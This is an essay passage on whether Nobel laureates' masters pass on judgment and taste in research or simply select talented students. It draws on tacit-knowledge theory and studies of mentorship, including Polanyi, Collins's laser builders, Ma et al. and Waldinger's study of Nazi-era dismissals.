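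The washouts Lederberg asked about are missing from the testimony as well as from Zuckerman's statistics. Suppose two students in one laboratory both learn to look for important problems, but the first spends ten years on an important problem that nobody can yet solve. Only the second becomes a laureate and credits the advice with making their career. Lederberg thought that his own washouts might be due to "not having been ruthless enough in initial selection". If so, a master's record depends partly on which students the master turned away.

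Dörfler and Eden's interviews include one failed apprenticeship, described by the master. Yale Patt, one of the two computer architects, took on an enthusiastic student who looked suitable on paper, despite having misgivings. The student lost a year, and Patt still felt guilty about it. He has since turned away applicants when he feels they are not on the same wavelength as him. Nobody seems to have asked the student whether the problem was the match with Patt, the supervision or the project.

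Not all of these memories are grateful. Zuckerman also used comments on Morgan by his former student Hermann Muller, who won the 1946 prize in medicine. Lederberg warned her that Muller was notoriously jealous about priority, and left her to judge whether jealousy had shaped his comments or Morgan had really hurt him. Monod remembered Morgan's laboratory as a revelation. Both accounts may be accurate, since Muller had competed for credit there and Monod was a visitor.

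Laureates also have an interest in crediting these lineages to judgment passed from master to apprentice, because if friends on the inside helped, some of them may not deserve the prize. Krebs emphatically rejected favouritism as an explanation, citing the committees' reputation for integrity. De Duve, who was more candid, was sure that people sometimes try to influence the committees and suspected a couple of instances, but he still thought the craft was what mattered.

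An apprentice may also credit the master for high standards learned from many people in the laboratory. Krebs said that students learn as much from each other as from their professors. Warburg's laboratory shared a building with that of another laureate, Otto Meyerhof, and the young scientists around Krebs included two future laureates, Severo Ochoa and Fritz Lipmann. Paul Berg, who won the 1980 chemistry prize, told Dörfler and Eden something similar about the Stanford biochemistry department. Arthur Kornberg, also a laureate, had brought a group there from St Louis, and its members ate lunch together every day and freely shared unfinished results.

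Interviewing both master and apprentice may not reveal what the apprentice learned. Dörfler and Eden interviewed the economics laureate Robert Lucas and his former apprentice Edward Prescott, also a laureate. Lucas said that they did some nice work together before Prescott took "some paths that I wouldn't have walked down with him". Prescott called Lucas "the Sir Isaac Newton of the profession". They clearly admired each other, but in the passages quoted neither names anything that Prescott learned.

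Dörfler and Eden conclude that people probably cannot reach the highest level of expertise without some form of apprenticeship. Their interviews with nineteen successful people cannot show this, because almost all scientists, including mediocre ones, have had a supervisor. They were more cautious in *What Can Extraordinary Researchers Tell Us About Doing Good Research?* (2019), where they admitted that they had "no absolute check" that the interviewees' stated views matched their real views or their practice.

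Another weakness of Zuckerman's interviews is that she did not push the laureates very hard. Lederberg thought she could have pressed more once she had shown that she was a serious scholar, and he did not feel that she had really drawn them into the analysis. When a laureate said he had learned taste, she could have asked him for a problem he would have chosen before meeting his master and rejected afterwards. His answer would have been much more informative than general praise.

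Even so, the testimony is good evidence that many future laureates had close contact with people of excellent judgment and felt that it changed their own. Chemists, biologists and physicists in several countries described demanding critics and masters who cared about important problems, some of them long before Zuckerman's book made the idea familiar, and they probably did not all invent this. The testimony is much weaker evidence on whether they would have developed the same judgment anyway. Chariker and colleagues note that most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had been quite selective about their masters, so they may have arrived with some taste already.

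Lederberg's tribute to Ryan as his principal source deserves more weight than most, because he gained no prestige by naming Ryan. Praising a famous teacher also flatters the student, and Lederberg could easily have presented himself as the heir of Tatum, the future laureate who supervised his doctorate. He asked Zuckerman what her other respondents had said about "less visible figures, who are not necessarily always great investigators".

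Her transcripts might still provide an answer, because 34 of the 55 laureates had worked under a laureate and 21 had not. If those 21 describe learning standards and taste from their teachers in much the same words as the other 34, then apprentices can learn good judgment from many scientists who never win a prize. If they describe teaching themselves, or say little about their teachers, the case for laureate masters becomes stronger.

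## How judgment can pass between people without being written down

De Duve could not say what the craft of research consisted of, and Arrow could "just see" that a student's idea would fail. If masters cannot state their standards, apprentices must pick them up without instruction.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of how judgment might pass between people without being written down. He started from the fact that people know things they cannot fully put into words or rules, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle. This is called tacit knowledge.

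### Polanyi's argument for apprenticeship

Polanyi set out his case in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). It has five steps:

1. Skilled people succeed by following rules they do not know they are following. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a curve that depends on the bicycle's lean and the square of its speed, but hardly any cyclist could give the formula.
2. Scientific judgment is a skill of this kind. No rule settles how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, so each scientist has to decide.
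3. Nobody can prescribe a rule they do not know, so a master cannot hand over judgment as a set of instructions.
4. That leaves example. In a passage that Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, quotes, Polanyi wrote that apprentices who watch and imitate a master absorb the rules without noticing, even rules that the master could not state.
5. A beginner cannot yet tell which of the master's habits matter. The apprentice therefore has to copy them on trust at first, without proof that they are good.

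Polanyi expected students' trust in their master to be temporary. In 1946 lectures that the sociologist Edward Shils discusses in *On the Tradition of Intellectuals*, he said students rely less on authority and more on their own judgment as they mature. Until then they will copy the master's mistakes along with everything else. Shils thought dogmatic teachers were fairly rare and absent from the most creative places, but he gave no evidence for this.

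The third step is the weakest, because somebody else may work out a rule that the master cannot state. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepted that researchers who film a skilled movement can identify some of its parts, but argued that a pupil who has learned the parts must still discover the knack of combining them, which no teacher can do for the pupil. Nyíri doubted that such knowledge is always beyond words. By 1988 computer programs were making some medical diagnoses, using rules of thumb that their designers had laboriously extracted from experienced doctors.

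Nyíri also pointed out that he had never been apprenticed to a cyclist. He learned to ride by falling off repeatedly until he could sometimes stay on. This is a good objection to Polanyi's favourite example, but it strengthens the case for masters in science. A beginner on a bicycle discovers a mistake within seconds, whereas a student who chooses a poor problem may not find out for years. The student therefore has to rely on the master's reaction for early correction.

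Polanyi's example of medical diagnosis is closer to what an apprentice in science needs. A student learning to hear an abnormal heart sound listens to patients with and without it side by side while an expert says which is which, and continues until they can satisfy the expert. Neither has to describe the sound, but the expert has to label the cases correctly.

People can learn from labels without knowing what they have learned. In one experiment that Polanyi cited, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Telling syllables apart is much simpler than judging research, so the experiment shows only that this kind of learning is possible.

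### The laboratories that copied a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins looked at how working scientists acquire a skill that the literature describes. He studied the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

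The laser was neither large nor expensive, and somebody who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Yet several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. People also told Collins about two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both had failed.

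The written instructions fell short partly because the builders themselves did not know everything that mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins cited the wire between a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, and the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows this connection but not its length. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

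Laser builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

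Some scientists withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have done the work, but that its contents are "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked because visitors did not know what to ask.

Secrecy is different from tacit knowledge, and the need for a short wire did not remain tacit for long. Once somebody had noticed that the length mattered, "Keep the wire short" was a good written instruction. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American group set out to build one from the article, but began by telephoning its authors. Collins's study is therefore good evidence that people pass on knowledge through personal contact that nobody has yet written down, but much weaker evidence that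 such knowledge cannot be written down. Collins chose a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge is easy to see there, and admitted that this probably made the field unusually suitable for his argument. Pinch (2013) has also questioned some of Collins's conclusions from particular examples.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

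These cases suggest that even a technique such as building a laser has an unwritten part. They are less helpful about taste, because a builder can test directly whether a laser works. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so a builder who had missed something knew it the same day.

Collins ran into the opposite situation when he tried to extend his study to detectors of gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1972 physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything, so Collins could not tell whose detector worked. He briefly thought his project was ruined.

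Choosing a research problem is much more like building an early gravitational-wave detector than like building a laser, because there is no clear test of success. A laser's builders know it works when the beam makes a wall smoke. An apprentice can visit the master every day for five years and acquire exactly the master's taste in problems without either of them seeing comparable evidence that the taste is good.

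### How an apprentice might learn taste

In his 1946 lectures, Polanyi hinted at what an apprentice should watch: how the master chooses problems, reacts to unexpected difficulties, talks about other people's research and constantly toys with ideas that will come to nothing. Shils applied the idea to taste. He thought young scientists acquire the knack of perceiving important problems through long and intensive contact with someone who has it. Neither broke the process into stages or tested it, but it could plausibly work as follows.

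Published papers describe the problems a scientist pursued, but seldom the many others the scientist considered briefly and abandoned. An apprentice in the laboratory sees both, while someone who reads only the papers sees good choices with nothing to compare them with, like a medical student who hears only abnormal hearts.

An apprentice who waits for the master's opinion will often feel that they would have said the same. Writing down a guess beforehand prevents this, and the wrong guesses show where the apprentice's taste differs from the master's. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, practice this deliberately.

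Apprentices can learn judgment by having their own choices corrected. Watching the master teaches them only about problems the master happens to think of. When they propose their own problems, they reveal mistakes they would never have thought to ask about, which the master can then correct.

**Seeing the results.** Eventually some of the projects succeed or fail. This is by far the slowest stage, and the only one that tests the master's taste as well as the apprentice's.

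### A student ranks five projects

Suppose a new doctoral student joins a laboratory that studies how bacteria survive antibiotics, and has five possible projects:

- *Survivors*: find out why a few cells in a colony survive a dose that kills their genetically identical neighbours. The laboratory has just bought a microscope that can follow single cells.
- *Dye*: check a rival laboratory's surprising claim that a common food dye makes bacteria resistant.
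- *Survey*: measure how well 40 strains survive a familiar antibiotic.
- *Precision*: reduce the error in the laboratory's growth measurements from 5% to 2%.
- *Prediction*: work out from a bacterium's genes alone whether it will become resistant to drugs that do not exist yet.

The master privately ranks the five projects in the order given here. The student writes down a ranking, hears one comment from the master, and tries again. Five projects make ten pairs, so one way to score the student is to count the pairs they put in the same order as the master. Random guessing would get five right on average.

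| Round | Student's ranking, best first | Pairs that match the master's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prediction, survey, survivors, precision, dye | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | Survey, precision, survivors, dye, prediction | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | Survivors, survey, precision, dye, prediction | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | Survivors, dye, survey, precision, prediction | 10 of 10 |

In the first round, the student ranks the most ambitious question first. The master ranks it last because nobody can say what the first experiment would be. The student then overcorrects and ranks the two safest projects highest.

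After the second round, the master asks what anyone would do differently if they knew the growth rate to within 2%. The student has no answer and realizes that the survey has much the same weakness, so *Survivors* goes to the top.

The student still ranks the dye project near the bottom because the rival's claim is probably false. The master agrees, but points out that checking it would take two weeks and that the laboratory would have to change its plans if it were true. The student had considered the chance of success but ignored how little time the check would take.

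The perfect score in round four proves very little, because by then the master has revealed most of the answers. A fairer test would use five projects that the two have never discussed. If the student gets eight of the ten pairs right, that is encouraging, but 14 of the 120 possible rankings would score eight or better, so a student guessing at random would do as well about one time in nine. A second such score on another five projects would be much more convincing, since guessing would produce two in a row only about once in 73 attempts.

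Even then, the score measures agreement with the master, not whether the master is right. Four years later, the *survivors* project has produced a good paper and the dye claim has turned out to be false, but another laboratory has found a way to make the predictions that the master thought hopeless. This one result cannot show whether the master was right at the time and the method came later, or whether the student's first instinct was better than it looked.

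### Turner's objection

Suppose a second student also scores ten out of ten, but without thinking about first experiments or what a result would change. This student has only noticed that the master loves the new microscope, enjoys proving rivals wrong, finds calibration boring and distrusts computers, which is enough to produce the same ranking.

The two students have learned different things from the master, although they seem to have learned the same thing. When someone proposes a computing project with an obvious first step and an important answer, only the first student will want to do it.

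The American philosopher Stephen Turner made a general objection of this sort to the idea of shared tacit knowledge. *The Social Theory of Practices* (Turner, 1994) argues that there is no plausible mechanism by which a hidden practice could pass from one person to another. A learner sees only what other people do, not what goes on inside them to produce it. Each learner therefore builds their own habits, and as long as these lead to similar behaviour, nobody has reason to suspect that the habits differ. On this view, there is no single thing called "Warburg's standards" that Krebs could have received.

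Walter Gulick, a scholar of Polanyi's work, replied in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) that Turner had overcorrected with a needlessly atomistic account, which leaves individual habits to explain everything. Collins later went further and placed some tacit knowledge in society itself. In Taber's (2013) summary of the theory, a society connects people's brains much as a brain connects its neurons, and individuals draw on what the whole group knows.

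A group can correct its members more thoroughly than one master can. Colleagues who did not share the master's dislike of computers would probably soon correct the second student. But saying that the knowledge belongs to the group does not explain how any one person acquires it, which was Turner's question.

Polanyi could have accepted much of the objection. By 1962 he was saying that teaching always leaves a gap, which pupils have to close by discovering for themselves what the teacher could not tell them. Two pupils might well close it differently. A master can still be extremely useful, because a student needs only habits that lead to good choices on problems neither of them has seen, not a copy of the master's mind. Varied examples help, since each new kind of problem is another chance to expose the wrong habits.

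The objection is stronger against the idea of a long lineage. Suppose each apprentice agrees with their own master on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts about whether a project is worth doing, and the disagreements fall at random. An apprentice's apprentice will then agree with the original master on 82%. After seven links, the distance from Berthollet to Krebs, agreement falls to about 60%, compared with 50% for coin-tossing. The 90% is invented, but any figure much below 100% leads to a similar decline. This could be why Kekulé, Warburg and Krebs remembered such different lessons.

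Standards could last longer if something outside the lineage kept correcting them. When experiments quickly expose careless work, each generation can relearn caution from its own failures, and later scientists will resemble earlier ones even if none of them copied their teachers. This kind of correction probably helps preserve standards of work more than it helps preserve taste.

### How much of taste fits on paper

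Several eminent scientists have published advice on choosing problems. Peter Medawar, a British biologist who shared the 1960 prize in medicine, warned in *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979) that dull problems lead to dull answers. He had earlier called science the art of the soluble, because scientists get no credit for failing at problems beyond them.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Labs, made a similar point in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He did not count time travel as an important problem, however large the consequences would be, because nobody has a reasonable way to attack it. In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon charted projects by feasibility and interest. He also advised new students to spend about three months choosing a project before committing to it.

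This advice is quite good and would have saved the student two rounds. Hamming's test rules out *prediction*, and Medawar's warning counts against *precision* and the survey. So at least part of taste can be written down, and a student can learn that part in an afternoon of reading, without a master.

The student cannot learn from Alon's chart where to put the points. To rank the dye project correctly, the student has to know that the check would take two weeks, not six months, and that a positive result would upset the laboratory's plans. Polanyi called rules like these maxims. In a passage quoted by Front Porch Republic, an American online magazine, he wrote that they can guide only someone who already has some practical knowledge of the art. Immanuel Kant had seen the same difficulty in the eighteenth century. A doctor may know every rule of medicine and still not recognize that one of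 them applies to a patient, and a further rule about when to apply the rules would raise the same question again. Kant thought that examples and practice could sharpen a person's judgment, but that nothing could supply it to someone who had none.

Hamming's experience suggests that good advice is easy to ignore. He used to eat lunch with the chemists at Bell Labs and ask them what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. They soon stopped welcoming him. One chemist later thanked him and said he had thought about the question all summer, although he did not believe it had changed his research.

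But examples can be written down too. A laboratory could record every project it considered in a year, with the master's verdict, the reasons and the eventual result. A student on another continent could then cover up the verdicts, guess them, and check. Tsoukas, a management scholar, would expect much to be lost, since he rejects the idea that tacit knowledge is just waiting to be made explicit. He may be right about the half-formed reactions that a student sees across a lunch table. The verdicts are easy to write down, but scientists may keep them private, as the laser builders did with their knowledge, because a list of good unused ideas is valuable to a competitor.

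## Selection: whether masters find talent or form it

According to the selection explanation, able students and able masters choose each other, so the students would have succeeded anyway. If this is strictly true, a student of a given ability has the same chance of a Nobel Prize under any master. The training effect (the difference a master makes to what a given student later achieves) is then zero, even if the student learns a great deal from the master.

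A simple calculation shows that selection can produce a large share of laureates with laureate masters even if teaching contributes nothing, though hardly anyone would defend so extreme a view.

### A thousand students

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 doctoral students, 50 are very able. One in ten of the very able will win a prize whoever teaches them, and none of the others will, so there are five winners. The masters are excellent judges of talent, and 18 of the 20 students they take between them are very able.

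On average, 1.8 of those 18 will win. The masters have therefore trained 2% of the students but 36% of the winners. A student in one of their laboratories has a 9% chance of a prize, compared with about 0.3% for a student anywhere else. An applicant who saw these figures would want a place with a master, even though getting one would not change the applicant's chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on how well the masters choose, so the table varies that and keeps the other numbers fixed. The last column gives the training effect needed to raise the masters' share of winners to 52%, the share Zuckerman found.

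| Very able students among the masters' 20 | Masters' share of winners with no training effect | How many times the masters' teaching must multiply a very able student's chances to reach 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 10% | 9.8 |
| 1 (choosing at random) | 2% | Impossible |

If masters chose students at random, they would have only one very able student among them, and could not train 52% of the winners even if that student were certain to win. If they chose very well, their teaching would only have to double a student's chances to reach that share. Teaching may not need to have any effect, because masters who filled 26 of their 30 places with very able students would train 52% of the winners by selection alone.

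Economics offers some evidence on how well anyone can spot talent in a 23-year-old. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied about 8,000 people who earned doctorates in economics and related subjects at eight elite American universities. These programmes are extremely selective. MIT's economics department, for example, admitted 27 of 895 applicants in 2024. Yet fewer than 60% of the graduates ever publish in one of the 137 or so most influential journals. Later cohorts are barely more productive than the class of 1989, although admission has become harder.

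Some of those graduates wanted jobs in finance or government, so not all of them were chosen wrongly. Masters who have watched a student work can also judge better than an admissions committee. Even so, 18 correct choices out of 20 looks like an overestimate, and if a master gets only 10 right, training would need to have a large effect to produce Zuckerman's figure.

### Choosing on both sides

Zuckerman described "bilateral associative selection", in which masters looked for promising apprentices while apprentices looked for promising masters. According to Chariker and colleagues, a number of the laureates she interviewed had collaborated with laureates other than their mentors. This is weak evidence for selection, because these apprentices seem to have had a knack for getting close to excellent scientists that didn't depend on any one master.

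Apprentices who chose their masters before those masters had won the prize already needed some of the taste that they later credited to them. It is therefore unclear whether the masters taught this taste or whether it led the apprentices to choose them.

Selection also continues after the student arrives. A master soon notices which new students are doing well, and may give them the best problems, more time and introductions to visiting colleagues. A student whose first experiment failed through bad luck may get none of this. The favoured students will rightly remember excellent training, but the master gave it to them because they already looked likely to succeed.

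The historian of science Elisabeth Crawford questioned whether Zuckerman's account applied outside the United States. The two Cambridge case studies by Bukodi et al. partly answer her question, but two cases cannot show how often masters and apprentices choose each other or how much of the laureates' success that choice explains.

Bukodi et al. also addressed Crawford's doubt about whether scientists at the very top are socially distinctive. They defined two British "ultra-elites", one more strictly than the other, and compared their members' social origins and education with those of other elite scientists. Social stratification was hardly greater in the looser ultra-elite than among other elite scientists, but it was greater in the stricter one. Masters may therefore select partly for advantages that began at home or at school. If so, the "very able" students in the calculation are those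 who look very able to a professor, and some equally talented people never reached the interview.

### A field about to yield prizes

A master and apprentice may also both win because they worked in a field whose discoveries were about to win prizes. In that case, the master need not have picked an unusually able student or taught the student anything special.

The laboratories around Krebs in Berlin are a possible example. Warburg, Meyerhof, Krebs and Lipmann all won Nobel Prizes for research on how cells use oxygen and fuel. Biochemists had recently acquired methods for measuring these reactions, and many of the main pathways were still unknown. A good chemist who entered the field in 1926 had far better prospects than an equally good one who entered in 1890 or 1980.

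Luck in choosing a field is hard to distinguish from taste, because much of taste is recognizing which fields are about to open up. But if Warburg saw the opportunity and Krebs merely joined him, Krebs would have benefited from Warburg's taste without acquiring any. A student like that should do well on the master's topic but badly after leaving it, while one who had acquired the master's taste should be able to succeed elsewhere.

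*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, a 2021 study, reports that prizes have multiplied worldwide while becoming more concentrated in a small network of elite scientists and their mentees. Good teaching, good selection and a few booming fields would each produce this concentration, so it does not help to distinguish between them.

### Matching the mentors

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is the most direct attempt to separate training from selection in the careers of prizewinners. It uses the records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. It covers many scientific prizes besides the Nobel.

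The ideal experiment would assign equally talented students to mentors at random, which nobody could do to real careers. Ma and colleagues tried to approximate it by matching the mentors:

1. They put mentors into groups of six with near-identical records, where one member of each group later won a prize and the other five did not.
2. They matched them on 11 measures: discipline, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations), the average standing of the journals they published in, number of students, number of coauthors, expertise in particular topics, rank of university, and gender. For measures that change over a career, the match had to hold year by year until the prize.
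3. They assumed that mentors with equal records and reputations attract equally talented students.
4. They compared the future prizewinners' students with the other mentors' students. They included a future prizewinner's students only if they had graduated before the prize, since the prize itself might attract better applicants.

They then repeated the comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. These students could hardly have known the prize was coming, and had mostly made their own reputations by the time it was awarded.

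| Student's later success | Students who graduated before the mentor's prize | Students who graduated at least 10 years before it | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 times as likely | 5.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times as likely | 4.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Higher citation impact | 1.8 times as likely | 2.0 times | Not estimated |

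Ma and colleagues also counted "superstars", scientists who won a prize, belonged to the Academy and ranked in the top quarter of their field for citations. Students of the future prizewinners were 5.4 times as likely to become superstars in the raw data, and 1.5 times as likely in the regression.

The regression estimates are much smaller because they adjust for other differences between the students, such as university rank, number of coauthors and how often other scientists cited them. If a mentor teaches a student to do work that other scientists want to cite, adjusting for citations removes some of the mentor's own contribution, so the fall from 5.2 to 2.1 does not isolate the effect of selection. But the adjustments cannot remove differences in talent that the records fail to capture, so the true training effect could be above or below 2.1.

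The estimate for election to the Academy is also fragile. The published coefficients and standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.03 to 2.0, which barely excludes no effect, compared with about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes. A mentor's membership in the Academy predicted a student's election better than a mentor's future prize did, with odds about 2.1 times as high. Members of the Academy elect new members, so this may reflect patronage more than training. The student's own prize accounted for 74% of the link between a prizewinning mentor and the student's election.

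### Late success on different topics

For about the first ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students published less than the other mentors' students and averaged fewer citations (28 a year, compared with 37). After that, they moved ahead on papers, citations and h-index, and stayed ahead.

Ma and colleagues think this slow start makes their test conservative, because scientists with an early lead normally extend it. The slow start might also reflect good taste in problems, since a student who learned to work on important problems would have less to show after five years than one who learned to publish quickly, but more after fifteen.

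But the early gap weakens the claim that the two groups were equally good at the start. They may have differed in ambition or patience before they met their mentors. The mentors' fame may also have contributed, since many would have won their prizes during those first ten or fifteen years, and a student whose old supervisor has just become famous may find it easier to get noticed.

The second pattern is that students who worked on different topics from their mentors were more likely to win prizes, join the Academy and become superstars. Those who wrote a large share of their papers with their mentors were less likely to do any of these. According to the paper's text, a student who wrote every paper with the mentor had odds of winning a prize four to five times lower than a student who wrote none with the mentor. The paper's regression table implies a factor of 16 or more, so the size of the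 difference is uncertain, although both figures clearly favor the more independent students.

This counts against the idea that apprentices succeed simply because they inherit a booming topic, since those who stayed on the topic should then have done best. A booming field could still explain their success, because two biochemists working on quite different topics can benefit from the same new instrument.

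A correlation between leaving a mentor's topic and later success does not prove that leaving causes the success. The share of a scientist's papers written with the mentor partly reflects career length, because someone who gives up research soon after the doctorate may have written every paper with the mentor, while someone with a 40-year career has had decades to write papers without them. Unusually able students may also be the ones who can work independently.

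### Would the better students have noticed?

The comparison assumes that matched mentors attract equally talented students. Ma and colleagues checked this in several ways. Almost identical shares of the two groups of students took their first jobs at universities in each of three ranks. The students in both groups later supervised similar numbers of students themselves, and a sample showed no significant difference in IQ scores.

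These checks suggest that there were no large differences between the two groups, but they could miss small ones at the top. Nearly two-thirds of each group took first jobs in the middle rank, which must have included people of very different promise. IQ is also a poor measure of taste in problems, because a doctoral student can be brilliant at solving puzzles without knowing which ones are worth solving.

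The more basic difficulty is that applicants know things that bibliographic records leave out. Ma and colleagues call the future prizewinner's skill "hidden" because the prize has not yet revealed it. But it must also be hidden from applicants, or the best of them would choose that mentor, and still be visible enough in the laboratory for students to learn it. Both conditions can be met, but not easily. An applicant who visits two professors with the same publication record may find one far more exciting to talk to, and Zuckerman's laureates were the kind of people who would have noticed.

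Even after matching, selection alone can produce a result as large as the one Ma and colleagues found. In the example of 1,000 students, suppose that 100 have top grades, including all 50 of the very able. The masters take their 20 students from this group, and 18 of them are very able, as before. A researcher who compares only students with top grades finds that 9% of the masters' students win prizes, against 4% of the other 80. The ratio is 2.25, slightly above the regression estimate of 2.1, even though the masters' training has no effect in this example.

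Ma and colleagues suggest that students acquired tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems, frame questions, reply to reviewers and present results well. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the students' careers and did not measure it, and they ask future researchers to measure the components of tacit knowledge directly.

### When did the mentors become exceptional?

If future prizewinners already had a special ability while training these students, it might show in their own papers. In *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), again including Ma and Uzzi, collected the records of 7,353 winners of 2,460 different prizes. Where they could, they matched each winner with up to five scientists in the same field who had started at about the same time and had similar publication and citation records each year until the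 prize.

They used three measures of innovation: whether a paper combined earlier work in unusual ways, whether it connected a topic's foundations with its latest findings, and how many disciplines it brought together. Until four or five years before the prize, the future winners and their peers scored about the same on all three. Then the winners' papers became more innovative. The gap was widest in the year of the prize and lasted for the rest of their careers.

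The success of early students is a problem for the idea of a long-standing hidden ability. Students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize left when the mentor's papers were, on average, no more innovative than those of matched peers. Yet these students were 5.7 times as likely as others to win prizes themselves, about the same as students who graduated later. If they were learning how to do exceptional research, they were learning it before their mentors' papers showed it.

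The idea could still be right. Good judgment may take a decade to show in published work, particularly if the mentor has chosen a hard problem. All three measures also depend on citation patterns, which may miss what an apprentice sees in the laboratory. For example, a mentor with superb standards of evidence could write papers that score low for novelty.

Selection can also explain the results if the mentors attracted better students for reasons that do not appear in publication records. Tian and colleagues do not treat their results as causal because people can predict some prizes from media coverage, publication records and "informal conversations". A student could choose a future prizewinner after hearing from others in the department that one professor is more interesting than another, even though few students could predict a prize ten years ahead.

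### What happened when professors disappeared

A better test is to study students who lost good teachers for reasons unrelated to the students. Nazi Germany made this possible when it expelled its Jewish and politically suspect professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsions to study 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938.

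On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the government passed the law that removed them. By the end of 1934 it had removed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. The dismissed professors were younger on average than their colleagues and much more influential, having produced 47% of the 224 professors' citation-weighted publications. They included John von Neumann, Richard Courant and Richard von Mises.

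The losses varied widely across the 33 departments. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics there was doing without its Jews, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more". Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. In a few departments, the measured average quality of the professors rose because those who left had been below it.

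Waldinger measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work from 1925 to 1932. He then compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that lost professors and in those that did not. Because he looked at changes within each department, the comparison is not distorted by lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen always having attracted stronger students than Rostock. The comparison does require that the departments were on similar trends before 1933, and he reports several checks that they were.

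A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality had large effects on students:

| Outcome | Average for all 690 students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

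Selection alone cannot easily explain these results. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss based on the students' talent, and the findings did not change when the analysis left out Jewish students, whose own careers the regime was wrecking. Mathematics students also need little equipment, so the loss of a laboratory cannot account for much.

However, students could still have moved. German students changed university about once on average, and the best often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to work with a leading mathematician. After 1933 some of these students would presumably have gone elsewhere, lowering the average talent of graduates from the departments that had lost professors. This is less of a concern for students who were already well into a dissertation when their professors left.

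Waldinger estimated the value of a good department, not of a particular master. A student at Göttingen in 1934 had lost seminars, critics and examiners along with a supervisor. The student had also lost people who could write recommendation letters, which Waldinger found strikingly similar to today's, so some of the effect on later professorships may be patronage. Patronage seems unlikely to explain the effect on whether dissertations were published in top journals, though, because that depends largely on the mathematics.

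Supervisors seem to have mattered. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local faculty strongly affected doctoral students but had no effect on the productivity of established professors, who depended instead on their coauthors elsewhere. A good department appears to have helped people who were still learning the work. If it had helped mainly through prestige or a stimulating atmosphere, the professors should have benefited too.

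Still, these outcomes are far more modest than a Nobel Prize. Waldinger showed that better teachers turned more students into mathematicians whom others cited at least once. Only 3.2% of the 690 students received more than 100 lifetime citations. A teacher who can help an average student produce cited work may or may not be able to turn an excellent student into a laureate.

### A change of adviser

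Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, came closer to measuring the effect of an individual adviser. They studied a leading Japanese graduate programme in physics, where students usually work under the same professor through a two-year master's degree and then a doctorate. If the professor retires, moves away or dies before they finish, the students generally stay and continue under someone else.

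Kikuchi and Nakajima looked at how much each student's publication record improved between the two degrees, which removes any fixed difference in talent between students. They then compared groups that had changed advisers with groups that had not. If advisers were interchangeable, improvement should vary by about the same amount in both. It varied more in the groups that had changed advisers, as it would if some students had moved from a poor adviser to a good one and others had done the opposite.

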